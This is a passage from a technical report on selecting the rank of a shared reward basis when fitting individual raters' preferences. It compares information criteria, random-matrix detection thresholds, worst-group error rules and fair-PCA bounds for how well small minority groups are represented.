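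Parallel analysis shuffles each column of the table separately, which destroys any shared pattern, and keeps the components that are stronger than their counterparts in the shuffled tables. It needs no parameter count. But shuffling preserves each column's total variance, including the part that comes from the majority's strong preferences, so these preferences raise the threshold that a minority's weaker pattern has to exceed.

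### Small groups as weak factors

Bai and Ng assume that each factor's total squared strength grows in proportion to the number of series (here, raters). Econometricians call such factors strong. A group with a fixed 10% share of raters meets this condition because its membership grows with the number of raters, from 20 among 200 to 2,000 among 20,000. The theorem guarantees that the criterion will eventually find the group's direction as the data grow, but not that it will find it in the current data, where the group has only 20 members. The theorem doesn't cover a group that stays at 20 members however many raters the developer recruits.

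In *Factor Models with Local Factors*, Freyaldenhoven (2021) studies factors that affect only some of the series. He contrasts them with the weak factors in Onatski's work, which affect every series slightly. He shows that PCA can estimate a local factor consistently if the number of affected series grows faster than the square root of the total.

His simulations included one local factor and one factor that affected every series. The table gives the average correlation between the estimated local factor and the true one.

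| Total series | Affected series | Correlation with the true factor |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 (6%) | 0.10 |
| 256 | 64 (25%) | 0.95 |
| 1,296 | 36 (3%) | 0.08 |
| 1,296 | 216 (17%) | 0.98 |

The square-root rule describes growth rates, so it gives no exact cutoff for a given dataset. With 200 raters, the square root is about 14, but whether 14 people are enough also depends on how consistently they choose and how many answers they judge.

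### How strong a minority direction must be

Random matrix theory gives a more specific answer. Suppose N raters all judge the same T pairs, with each choice coded as +1 or −1. Suppose also that only m raters still share a pattern once the majority's directions are removed. If a function predicts each of these m raters' choices with accuracy a, the correlation between the choices of any two of them is s = (2a − 1)². The true covariance matrix then has one eigenvalue of 1 + (m − 1)s, and the rest are about 1.

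In a finite table, noise spreads the estimated eigenvalues out, and the largest reaches about (1 + √c)², where c = N/T. Chakraborty, Mukherjee and Chakrabarti (2020), in *High dimensional PCA*, review the resulting threshold. If the true eigenvalue is no larger than 1 + √c, its estimate disappears into the noise, and in their words there is "no hope" of estimating the number of components. The group's direction is visible only if

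```
(m − 1) s > √(N/T),   or roughly   share × s > 1/√(N T)
```

where the group's share is m/N. Halving the share doubles the strength the direction needs. Since the accuracy a enters through a square, a small group has to be much more predictable than a large one.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that AIC needs a true eigenvalue to lie some distance above the visibility threshold, and that BIC fails to find the right number if the eigenvalues stay bounded as the table grows. This reverses the result for a fixed number of variables, where BIC is the reliable one. Freyaldenhoven shows that one of Bai and Ng's criteria amounts to a cutoff on the estimated eigenvalues, which makes it possible to compare all the criteria.

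The next table applies these conditions to 200 raters who all judge the same 225 pairs. It shows roughly how often a function must correctly predict the members' choices for each method to include it.

| Method | 20 members | 10 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible above the noise | 61% | 66% | 74% |
| AIC | 66% | 73% | 84% |
| BIC | 78% | 90% | impossible |
| Bai and Ng's cutoff | 80% | 93% | impossible |

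"Impossible" means that even five raters who always agreed with one another would not be enough. These figures come from large-table approximations. The AIC and BIC requirements are much lower than in the reward-basis example because this covariance model has no text coefficients, and one more direction adds only about one parameter per rater.

Missing data raise the threshold. If each rater judges a random fraction q of the pairs and the developer fills the gaps with zeros, s falls to roughly qs. If each rater's 225 comparisons were drawn from 7,500 pairs, the 20 members' choices would have to be about 77% predictable, instead of 61%, to be detectable at all. A reward model can do better because it uses the text to connect different pairs, but a developer who wants to find small groups still has good reason to give raters many pairs in common.

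### Why BIC's penalty is wrong for factorisations

The usual derivation of BIC assumes that the likelihood has a single peak that curves downward in every direction. A factorised model breaks this assumption when it has more functions than it needs. If a function has zero weight for every rater, its coefficients can take any values without affecting the predictions, so the likelihood is flat in those directions. Statisticians call such a model singular.

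For singular models, Drton and Plummer replace ½d, the multiplier of ln n, with the learning coefficient, which is at most ½d under ordinary smooth priors. They give values for reduced-rank regression, which has the same product structure as a reward basis. For a 5 × 3 matrix of true rank 1, the learning coefficient is 3.5 at rank 1 and 4.5 at rank 2. BIC uses 3.5 and 6, so its penalty for the redundant dimension is 2.5 ln n when it should be ln n. This helps explain why, in simulations, BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small.

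The learning coefficient depends on the true rank, which is what the developer wants to find. For each K, Drton and Plummer's singular BIC (sBIC) therefore calculates the penalty that would apply under every possible true rank up to K, then averages the results, weighting each by that rank's probability given the data. The calculation starts from the smallest model, where sBIC equals BIC, and moves upward. The penalty never exceeds BIC's, and sBIC still selects the true rank as the sample grows.

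For a reward basis with 200 raters and 4,096 embedding numbers, the general formula for reduced-rank regression gives a penalty of about 1,070 nats for a redundant second function, compared with BIC's 23,000. The 10% group's maximum gain of 3,100 nats would exceed the smaller penalty. But so could the gain from fitting noise, because the theory behind sBIC assumes that the sample is large relative to D and N, and 225 comparisons per rater are far too few to estimate 4,096 coefficients. sBIC also requires the learning coefficients in advance, which Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, see as a limit on the problems it can handle.

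### Is it right to leave out a weak direction?

People who favour these criteria can reply that a direction too weak to detect is also too weak to estimate. In Freyaldenhoven's simulations, the estimated local factor was almost unrelated to the true one when that factor affected few series. Adding a reward function estimated this poorly to the basis would give the minority an essentially random direction, which could make predictions for that minority worse.

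This is a good argument for omitting directions below the detection threshold, but BIC and Bai and Ng's criteria can also exclude directions that are visible in the data. In the table above, both methods leave out a function that predicts 70% of the choices of a 20-member group, even though it is well above the noise.

The 61% accuracy threshold applies when the developer searches all 200 raters for a group that nobody has identified. If the developer knows who the 20 members are and analyses their choices separately, N falls from 200 to 20, and their shared direction becomes detectable at about 56% accuracy.

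Freyaldenhoven also argues that small factors can be ignored because they hardly affect the aggregate in his economic models. An investor can diversify away a risk that affects only a few companies. But a rater has no similar way to make up for preferences that the basis leaves out, and a direction that is negligible for the population can still account for most of what that rater cares about.

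## Choosing the rank by worst-group or per-rater error

Under the third rule, the developer compares ranks by how well the basis fits the group it fits worst. This means dividing the raters into named groups, such as countries or age bands, and computing each group's average held-out error, E_g(K), at every rank. The worst-group error W(K) is the largest of these, and the rule has two versions:

```
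W(K) = max over groups g of E_g(K)

tolerance version:   the smallest K with W(K) ≤ τ
minimum version:     the K with the smallest W(K)
```

In the tolerance version, the developer sets in advance the largest error τ that is acceptable for any group. If the data are too noisy, there may be no rank that meets this tolerance. The minimum version always gives an answer, but it adds a function however small the gain. Either version can use per-rater error, which treats each rater as a group of one. The developer then usually replaces the maximum error with an upper quantile, such as the error that 95% of raters stay below.

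In the worked example from the background section, the worst-group errors at ranks 1, 2 and 3 were 4.5, 5.0 and 1.5 with noise included. Both versions therefore give rank 3 if the tolerance is between 1.5 and 4.5. But the error rises at rank 2 before it falls at rank 3, so a developer who adds functions one at a time and stops at the first increase would choose rank 1.

The rule only selects K, so the basis at each rank can still come from ordinary pooled fitting. Most research has kept the rank fixed and fitted the basis to the worst-off group. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) do this for ecosystem data in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, but they chose their rank with two conventional rules based on eigenvalue size. The closest precedent for the selection rule comes from classification. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong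 and colleagues (2026) add a low-rank correction to a trained classifier and, when the groups are known, choose its rank by worst-group accuracy on validation data. No one seems to have published a reward basis with its rank chosen this way.

### The case for the rule

A good average fit can hide a poor fit for a whole group, as it does at rank 2 in the worked example. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a recommender system that tolerates some loss of fit gives every majority user one of their favourite items but gives every minority user an item that is merely popular.

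A shared basis can fit one group worse than another even when both are equally represented in the data. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) applied PCA to photographs of faces and found a larger reconstruction error for women than for men. The gap remained when they sampled men and women with equal probability.

Developers often have the numbers they need to check how much accuracy differs between users. Bose and colleagues define accuracy separately for each user, but their tables report averages over users, with standard deviations over 20 random splits of the data. Those standard deviations measure how stable the average is across splits, not how much accuracy differs between users.

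The strongest argument for the rule is that later steps can't add a direction that the basis lacks. A new user's comparisons change only that user's K weights, so if the user's reward function lies outside the span of the basis, more comparisons can only bring the estimate closer to the best approximation within the span.

The same limit applies if the developer later combines the raters' rewards to train one language model. If rater i has influence a_i, the combined reward is

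```
Σ_i a_i r_i = Σ_i a_i (w_i · R) = (Σ_i a_i w_i) · R
```

which is another mixture of the same K functions, however the developer distributes influence. Voting doesn't help either, because two answers with the same scores on all K functions get the same reward from every modelled rater. Even if the developer gave the minority in the worked example complete control over the rank-2 model, it could not favour an answer for its score on the third function. The developer would have to go back to the comparisons and refit the basis. An unnecessary function is easier to deal with later, since a penalty can shrink its weights towards zero.

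### Which error to compare

Fries and colleagues give a small example in which the choice of error measure changes the result. Two groups of equal size each have a total variation of 1. The first group's variation along three axes is 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the second group's is 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The basis has rank 1.

| How the basis is fitted | Explained, group 1 | Explained, group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
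| To both groups pooled | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| To group 2 alone | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| To maximise the smaller explained share | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| To minimise the larger regret | 54% | 24% | 39% |

The pooled fit and the separate fit each explain none of one group's variation. The third fit uses a direction between the first and third axes and explains 36% for both groups. The last fit explains 54% for group 1 and only 24% for group 2, but both groups fall the same 36 percentage points short of what a basis of their own could explain, which is 90% for group 1 and 60% for group 2. With a second dimension, ordinary pooled fitting would explain the full 90% and 60%.

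Suppose a group has total variation T, of which the shared basis explains X, and that X* is the most any basis of the same rank could explain for that group. The four common measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Group that tends to come out worst |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | X | One with weak preferences |
| Reconstruction error | T − X | One with strong preferences |
| Normalised error | (T − X) / T | One whose preferences vary in many directions |
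| Regret | X* − X | One whose main directions differ from the other groups' |

For a single group at a fixed rank, all four measures lead to the same basis. Fries and colleagues prove that this does not hold in general for the worst of several groups. Explained variance and reconstruction error can then lead to different bases, but they agree if the developer divides both by T. Regret is the same whether calculated from errors or from explained variance.

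The first two measures depend on the scale of the rewards, which in the Bradley-Terry model reflects how consistently people choose. Reconstruction error therefore favours groups that choose decisively, while explained variance favours groups that choose less consistently. If the worked example had a third group with a total variation of 0.5, that group would have the lowest explained variance at every rank from 1 upwards, even if the basis fitted it perfectly. Normalised error avoids both problems. For the minority, it is 80% at ranks 1 and 2 and zero at rank 3.

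Developers can't observe the true rewards, so they have to measure error by log loss or accuracy on noisy comparisons. Suppose a perfect model could predict every choice in one group with 88% confidence, but only with 60% confidence in another. Its log losses would be 0.37 and 0.67 nats, so the second group would look worse at every rank, even though no basis could improve the predictions for that group.

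Regret can remove this difference. Fries and colleagues show that noise of equal strength in all directions adds the same amount to a group's error under the shared basis as under its own, so it cancels when regret subtracts one error from the other. In their simulations, noise levels differed between groups and the basis had the same rank as the signal. Fitting by regret gave nearly the same basis as clean data would, while fitting by reconstruction error gave a worse one.

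Minimising the largest raw error can also fail to select a basis that would help one of the groups. Samadi and colleagues give an example with two groups and a one-dimensional basis. Group B lies along a line, so one dimension can represent it perfectly. Group A spreads out equally in all directions, so every one-dimensional basis fits it equally badly. If A's error is larger, minimising the maximum error doesn't favour the direction that suits B. But A's regret is zero in every direction, so minimising the largest regret selects the direction that suits B.

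If the preferences of a group like A spread evenly over ten directions, a basis of rank K leaves (10 − K)/10 of the group's variation unexplained. A tolerance of 20% then requires eight functions, even if two are enough for everyone else. Normalising doesn't lower this number, because it depends on how many directions the preferences cover, not on how strong they are.

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) argue in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* that unequal errors need not mean that a shared basis treats groups unequally. They prefer to measure regret, and one version of their method minimises average error at a fixed rank while keeping the largest regret below a tolerance. Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis*, call the same quantity "disparity error" and define a basis as fair if every group has the same disparity error. Equal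 regret alone can't guide the choice of rank, because a basis with no functions gives every group a regret of zero.

### Why regret can mislead across ranks

Regret compares a group's error with that of its own best basis of the same rank. When K changes, so does this benchmark. The worked example shows what can happen to the minority, leaving out estimation noise:

| Rank K | Error under the shared basis | Error under its own best basis | Regret |
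|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the minority could choose its own basis, it would pick the third function at rank 1, leaving an error of 1, and add the first at rank 2, leaving no error. At rank 2, the shared basis instead adds the second function, which only the majority uses. The minority's error therefore stays at 4, but its regret rises from 3 to 4 because the error it could achieve with its own basis falls from 1 to 0. A developer with a regret tolerance of 3.5 would accept rank 1 and reject rank 2, even though rank 2 is better for the majority and no worse for the minority.

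A group can also have low regret when the basis fits it poorly. The group that spreads over ten directions has zero regret at rank 1, even though the basis leaves 90% of its variation unexplained, because no basis of rank 1 could fit it better. Zero regret is reasonable when comparing two bases of rank 1, but it is a poor reason to stop at that rank, since adding functions would improve the group's fit.

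The remedy is a benchmark that stays the same at every rank:

```
excess_g(K) = E_g(K) − b_g
```

Here b_g is group g's error under one reference model, such as a basis of the largest rank considered, fitted to that group alone. Since b_g doesn't depend on K, the group's excess error changes only when its error does. In the worked example, a rank-3 reference gives b_g = 0 for the minority, so the minority's excess error is 4, 4 and 0 at ranks 1, 2 and 3. With log loss, subtracting b_g also removes most of the difference in noise between groups.

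The reference rank determines how many functions a varied group can require. With a rank-10 reference, the group with ten equally important directions again needs many functions. With a rank-2 reference, its excess error is zero at K = 2 and negative at higher ranks, so it never needs more than two functions to meet a tolerance. The developer has to decide which reference rank is reasonable.

Small groups also make b_g hard to estimate. A basis fitted to 20 people can predict their held-out choices worse than the shared basis, which makes the group's regret negative. Kamani and colleagues mention small samples as one reason to learn a single basis for everyone. A developer could set b_g to the lowest error that any candidate model achieves for the group, measured on data not used to choose K.

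### What the rule guarantees for new groups

A basis chosen for today's raters may later be used for other people. Fries and colleagues prove that, for any basis, the largest error over all mixtures of the observed groups equals the largest error over the observed groups. A mixture is a group whose second moments (its average squared weights and products of weights) are a weighted average of those of the observed groups. For example, a new country would be a mixture if it had the same kinds of raters in different proportions.

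The proof is short for reconstruction error because a group's error is linear in its second moments. At rank 2, the majority in the worked example has an error of 0 and the minority an error of 4, so a new group drawn half from each has an error of 2. The new group's regret can't exceed the average of the two groups' regrets, because no single basis can fit either group better than that group's own best basis does.

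This part of the theorem holds for pooled fits as well as worst-case fits. So W(K) doesn't change if the developer counts every possible mixture as a group, and both versions of the rule select the same K. Fries and colleagues also prove that the basis with the smallest worst-group error at a given rank is the best one for the worst mixture, but pooled fitting has no such guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover a future group that gives weight to a fourth function that none of the observed groups used. That group's second moments would lie outside all the mixtures, and its error could be of any size. The theorem also doesn't bound the errors of individual raters. In the worked example, half of the minority could have a squared weight of 8 on the third function and the other half none. The group's average error at rank 2 would still be 4, but half of its members would have an error of 8.

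The guarantee is also exact only for the true second moments. For estimated moments, Fries and colleagues prove that it holds in the limit as the number of observations in the smallest group grows. For groups with little data, it holds only approximately, and how closely is unknown.

### Scoring each rater separately

Per-rater error doesn't require naming groups, but most raters supply too few comparisons to measure it well. In the split of PRISM that Eldagla and colleagues used, 1,029 raters each had between 8 and 32 held-out pairs, with a median of 15. The pretrained reward model predicted 59% of the choices, and the fitted population reward function predicted 63%.

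Suppose that all 1,029 raters had 15 held-out pairs, and that the model's true accuracy were exactly 60% for each of them. Chance alone would still produce some very low scores:

| Correct out of 15 | Observed accuracy | Expected number of raters with this score or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 |
| 4 | 27% | 10 |
| 5 | 33% | 35 |
| 6 | 40% | 98 |

The lowest observed accuracy would probably be 20%, even though the model is equally accurate for every rater. If the same raters each judged 15 new pairs, this minimum would change slightly more than half the time. Differences in the minimum between ranks would therefore mostly reflect chance. With only four held-out comparisons per rater, about as many as Bose and colleagues had on PRISM, roughly 16 of their 643 known raters would score zero.

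Named groups have the same problem on a smaller scale. If ten groups each supplied 50 independent comparisons and all had a true accuracy of 60%, the lowest observed accuracy would average about 49%. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and tested six measures of how much accuracy differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. All six overstated the differences, and did so more when the groups were smaller.

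Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, don't solve this, because resampling adds sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of equal true accuracy and computed ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. The intervals never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 repetitions. Intervals that subtracted both sources of noise contained it more than 99% of the time.

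A quantile varies less from sample to sample than a minimum. In the PRISM illustration, the 5% quantile of observed accuracy would be 40% in almost every sample, because about 50 raters lie below it, while the minimum depends on only one or two. But 40% is still 20 points below the true accuracy. A developer therefore has to compare the observed quantile with the quantile expected by chance if all raters had the same accuracy, and count only the difference as evidence that the model fits some raters worse.

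The variance allows a similar check. With 15 comparisons per rater at 60% accuracy, chance alone would give the observed accuracies a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 15 = 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 12.6 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation were 15 points, subtracting the chance variance would leave a standard deviation of about 8 points in the raters' true accuracies. This shows how much raters differ but doesn't identify the ones with low accuracy.

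Shrinkage gives better estimates for individual raters. *SureMap* (2024) describes the two extremes for measuring performance by group: use each group's own average, which is noisy when the group is small, or give every group the overall average, which is biased unless all groups are the same. A shrinkage estimate lies between them. For a rater with observed accuracy y on n comparisons, overall accuracy m and true variance v between raters, a simple version is

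```
estimate = m + s (y − m),   where s = v / (v + m(1 − m)/n)
```

With m = 60% and a true standard deviation of 8 points, s is about 0.29 for 15 comparisons. A rater with 3 correct answers out of 15 (20%) then gets an estimate of about 48%. With 150 comparisons, s is about 0.8, and the same observed accuracy gives an estimate of 28%.

However, shrinkage can overcorrect the estimates for the worst-served raters. The estimates vary less than the true accuracies, with a standard deviation of about 4 points here instead of 8, so the lowest estimate is usually too high. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) aims to minimize the average squared error across subgroups. A method can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about one unusual subgroup, which may be the one that matters most for a worst-group rule.

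Splitting each rater's held-out comparisons in half avoids part of this problem. The developer can use one half to find the tenth of raters with the lowest accuracy, and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. On PRISM, the second half would give about 100 raters and 700 comparisons for this group, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the model's true accuracy were 60% for every rater, the group would score about 60% on the second half, whatever its score on the first. With only seven or eight comparisons per rater to select on, the group would include many raters who were just unlucky, so its accuracy would be higher than that of the tenth the model truly fits worst. But if the developer keeps the same group at every K, they can compare its accuracy across ranks without mistaking bad luck for a bad fit.

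### Who counts as a group

The worst-group rule protects only the groups that the developer names, and convenient categories may not match differences in preferences. Suppose the developer in the worked example divides raters into four age bands, and the minority makes up a tenth of each. Every band then has an error of 0.4 at rank 2, even though the minority's error is 4. With the noise included, the worst-group rule gives the same scores as the average rule, so it also selects rank 2. The mixture theorem doesn't prevent this, because the age bands are mixtures of the two real groups, and a small error for a mixture puts no useful limit on the errors of its parts.

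Bose and colleagues make a related objection to predefined categories, which can overlook differences between the people within them. Finer categories help, but the data in each soon becomes sparse. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives an example with 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only six are Hispanic women over 80. The paper's method fits a regression to data from all the groups, and can give reliable performance estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But the developer still has to decide which characteristics to include. Lum and colleagues stress that no measure of the differences between groups can show whether the groups are the right ones.

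Leaving out a group can do more than withhold protection from it. Gourabathina and colleagues consider a model fitted to minimise the largest error among the known groups. They prove that in any population with at least two groups, there is at least one group whose omission has one of two results:

- the average fit is already among the best models for the worst of the remaining groups, so the worst-group objective need not improve on it, or
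- some model that is best for the worst of the remaining groups has a larger error on the omitted group than the average fit does.

The main step in the proof is that any model whose group errors differ from those of the average fit must be worse for at least one group, since otherwise it would have a lower average error. The proposition shows only that such a group exists, not that every omitted group suffers or how large the harm is.

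It is also about fitting a model, and choosing K works differently. Under pooled PCA, each larger basis contains the smaller ones, so adding functions never increases any group's reconstruction error. An omitted group has higher error if the rule stops before the basis includes that group's direction, or if the named groups need functions that only add noise for everyone else. At the worked example's 0.5 units of noise per function, three such functions would add 1.5 to the omitted group's error.

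Gourabathina and colleagues' own method doesn't need named groups. It gives more weight to examples where the trained classifier assigned a low probability to the correct label, finds the directions in which these examples vary most, and corrects the classifier only along those directions. Without group information, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. A developer could similarly look for missing reward functions by examining the comparisons that the current basis predicts badly. However, many of the errors made by a model with 60% accuracy may come from inconsistent choices instead of a missing function.

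## How many added dimensions a minority needs

The number of added dimensions a minority needs depends on the developer's goal. That goal may be to leave no reconstruction error for anyone, to make pooled fitting pick up the minority direction, or, more modestly, to serve the worst-off group as well as the best shared basis of a given rank would. People often treat these goals as one, although they require very different numbers.

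### No error for anyone

Suppose the majority's reward functions fill a space of a dimensions, the minority's fill a space of b dimensions, and the two spaces have c dimensions in common. The smallest basis that expresses every rater's rewards exactly has

```
rank = a + b − c
```

The minority therefore adds b − c functions to the ones the majority needs. In the worked example from the background section, the majority uses the first and second functions and the minority uses the first and third, so the rank is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. With more groups, the developer can take them one at a time and count only the dimensions outside the span of all the earlier groups. Checking the groups in pairs isn't enough. For example, if three groups each care about a different direction in the same plane, no two of them share a dimension, but two functions cover all three.

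In the formula, the required rank doesn't depend on the size of the group or how strongly its members care. A direction that only one rater cares about raises the required rank as much as one shared by a thousand raters. Exact representation is therefore very demanding for real data, where almost every direction matters slightly to someone.

Datasets from research on fair PCA, which looks for a basis that treats groups more evenly, show that fitting every group exactly can take most or all of the dimensions in the data. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) lists the number of dimensions that each group occupies. In COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with 189 features, the larger group occupies 165 dimensions and the smaller one 71. These sum to 236, so the groups must share at least 47 dimensions, and an exact basis needs between 165 and 189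 functions. In the credit data that Samadi and colleagues used, the error for both education groups reached zero only with all 21 dimensions. For raters, the count is useful only after the developer has decided which directions are too weak to matter.

A group can also fare badly because its preferences are complex. Kassab, George and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, simulated one group whose data had rank 3 and another whose data had rank 6, then fitted both with a single factorisation that allows no negative numbers. The rank-6 group still had a large error at rank 6 and above, although six functions of its own would have represented it perfectly. If the two groups' spaces don't overlap, the formula gives at least nine functions. In another simulation, two of three equally large groups lay in nearly the same space. At low ranks, those two usually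 had smaller errors than the third, so a group can be in the minority on a direction even if no other group is larger.

### When pooled fitting reaches the minority direction

Pooled PCA adds functions in order of their pooled second moments. Xu and colleagues write the pooled matrix as a weighted sum of the groups' own matrices, and under ordinary pooling each group's weight is its share of the data. If only a minority with share π uses a function, that function's pooled second moment is therefore π times its second moment within the minority.

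For the worked example, the pooled moments at any minority share are

```
first function:    4(1 − π) + π  =  4 − 3π
second function:   1 − π
third function:    4π
```

The third function, which only the minority uses, ranks above the second when 4π > 1 − π, that is, when the minority makes up more than 20% of the data. It would rank first only above 57%. At 10% it ranks last, even though it is four times as strong among minority raters as the second function is among majority raters.

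The majority in this example has only two functions. If it had a long tail of weaker ones, the minority direction could have to wait much longer. As an illustration, suppose the majority's j-th strongest direction has a second moment of j^(−α). With α = 1 the moments are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and with α = 2 they are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Suppose also that the minority direction is at right angles to all of these and has strength s among minority raters. Majority direction j then enters the basis before it if

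```
(1 − π) j^(−α) > π s,   which means   j < ( (1 − π) / (π s) )^(1/α)
```

The next table shows roughly how many majority directions come before the minority direction when s = 1. At this value, the minority direction matters as much to the minority as the strongest majority direction does to the majority. Where the formula gives a whole number, the last majority direction counted ties with the minority direction.

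| Minority share | Slow decline (α = 1) | Faster decline (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 5% | 19 | 4 |
| 1% | 99 | 9 |

With a slow decline (α = 1), a developer would need a basis of about 20 functions to include the direction of a 5% group. With a faster decline (α = 2), five would be enough. At rank 6, which Shenfeld and colleagues used on PRISM, the basis would include such a direction for groups above about 14% if α = 1 and above about 3% if α = 2. Stronger preferences can compensate for a small share. Doubling the preference strength s halves the number of functions needed when α = 1 and reduces it by about 30% when α = 2.

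A minority may have several directions of its own. If their strengths decline in the same way as the majority's, each one enters the basis only after a proportionate number of majority directions. In a large basis, a 10% group with s = 1 then gets about 25% of the functions if α = 2, about 10% if α = 1, and only about 1% if α = 1/2, where the strengths decline most slowly. Minorities therefore do worst under pooled fitting when the majority has many preferences of similar strength.

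These calculations assume that the minority direction does not overlap with the majority's. If it does, the earlier functions already express part of it. The calculations also treat the second moments as known, but in a real sample a direction must also be strong enough to detect.

When two dimensions explain nearly equal variance, chance can decide which is added first. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, simulated two groups that vary along perpendicular axes with nearly equal variance. One-dimensional PCA picked one axis in some samples and the other axis in others, and rarely a direction in between. The worked example would have the same problem at rank 2 if the minority's share were close to 20%. Two developers who sampled raters from the same population could then get different bases, one with an error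 of 4 for the minority and the other with no error.

### Matching the best compromise

For any rank d, a theorem by Samadi and colleagues bounds how many dimensions an efficient algorithm needs to match the best result that any d-dimensional basis can achieve for the worst-off group. The theorem doesn't show that one more function is enough to represent a minority, though the paper's subtitle, "One Extra Dimension", may suggest it.

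Finding the best compromise itself can be very hard. Tantipongpipat and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for d = 1 when the number of groups can grow, so no efficient method for all cases is likely to exist. Both papers therefore solve an easier problem:

1. Describe a basis by its projection matrix. This matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 for each of the d directions in the basis and 0 for every other direction. The variance that the basis explains for a group is a linear function of the matrix.
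2. Allow eigenvalues between 0 and 1, as long as they sum to at most d. A direction can now be partly in the basis. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. Its solution is at least as good as the best compromise, because every ordinary d-dimensional basis is still allowed.
3. Move to a corner of the set of solutions, where only a few eigenvalues can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

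The number of extra dimensions depends on how many eigenvalues can remain fractional at a corner. Samadi and colleagues keep the directions from the second step and solve again for the eigenvalues alone. With n directions, there are n + 1 unknowns: the n eigenvalues and the largest loss of any group. At a corner, n + 1 constraints must hold exactly. With two groups, only three constraints involve the groups' losses or the sum of the eigenvalues, so at least n − 2 of the exact constraints must fix an eigenvalue at 0 or 1. At most two eigenvalues remain fractional, and these two add up to 1. The solution then has d − 1 full directions and two partial ones, for a total of d + 1. With k groups, the same argument allows up to k fractional eigenvalues and therefore up to k − 1 extra dimensions.

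Tantipongpipat and colleagues get a smaller number by letting the partial directions rotate as well. A symmetric matrix with f(f + 1)/2 free entries describes f partial directions. The researchers hold fixed the results of all groups but one, along with the sum of the eigenvalues, and improve the remaining group's result as far as possible. This imposes k conditions. If the matrix has more than k free entries, it can change slightly in two opposite ways without violating any condition, so the solution isn't a corner. The algorithm can then keep changing the matrix until one of the eigenvalues reaches 0 or 1. At a corner, f(f + 1)/2 is therefore at most k, and the solution has at most d − 1 + f dimensions. The number of extra dimensions is at most

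```
⌊ √(2k + 1/4) − 3/2 ⌋
```

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For two groups, f can't be 2 because that would require three conditions, so no extra dimension is necessary.

| Groups | Extra dimensions, Samadi and colleagues | Extra dimensions, Tantipongpipat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 99 | 12 |

The two papers use the name "fair PCA" for different objectives. Samadi and colleagues minimise the largest regret, while Tantipongpipat and colleagues maximise the smallest explained variance and treat regret as a separate objective. The smaller bound holds for both objectives and for reconstruction error, because these measures differ only by a constant for each group. The choice of objective still affects which basis the algorithm finds and how unequal the groups appear. For PCA on the photographs of faces, Tantipongpipat and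 colleagues report that the errors for women and men differed by about 10%, but the regret for women was 5 to 10 times the regret for men.

The algorithm needs extra dimensions because it may not find the best d-dimensional basis, even though one exists. Tantipongpipat and colleagues give an example with three groups in two dimensions. The solution to the relaxed problem explains 1.75 units of variance for every group, but the best single direction explains only 1.53 for the worst-off group, so the algorithm's solution has to use both dimensions.

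Their experiments seldom needed the extra dimensions. They divided 30,000 credit-card customers into four and then six groups, and about 32,600 people from an income dataset into five. Almost every solution had exactly the target rank, and the rest exceeded it by one. Xu and colleagues prove that their version of the relaxed problem needs no extra dimension if, after the method has adjusted the groups' weights, the d-th eigenvalue of the pooled matrix is strictly larger than the next one. The three-group example fails this condition because its adjusted weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which give the pooled matrix the same eigenvalue, 1.75, in both directions.

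If a developer can't exceed rank d, the algorithm can aim for rank d − s, so that the s extra dimensions bring the total back to d. Tantipongpipat and colleagues guarantee that the smallest explained variance is then at least 1 − s/d of its best possible value. For ten groups and eight functions, s is 3 and the guarantee is 5/8, or about 63%.

### Why the best compromise may still be poor

None of these theorems guarantees a small error for the worst-off group. Suppose each of ten groups cares about one function that no other group uses. The best single function is an equal mixture of all ten, and it explains 10% of each group's variation. The bound allows three extra dimensions, so the theorem guarantees that we can efficiently find at most four functions that explain at least 10% of every group's variation, but representing all ten groups exactly takes ten functions.

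A shared fit can be poor even with only two groups. Samadi and colleagues give an example in which each group fits well on its own line, but any shared line either favours one group or leaves both with a substantial error.

The guarantee also requires fitting the basis to the worst-off group. A pooled basis with one more function can be worse for the minority than the best compromise at the lower rank. The worked example shows this:

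| Rank | Pooled fit: majority error | Pooled fit: minority error | Best compromise: error of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

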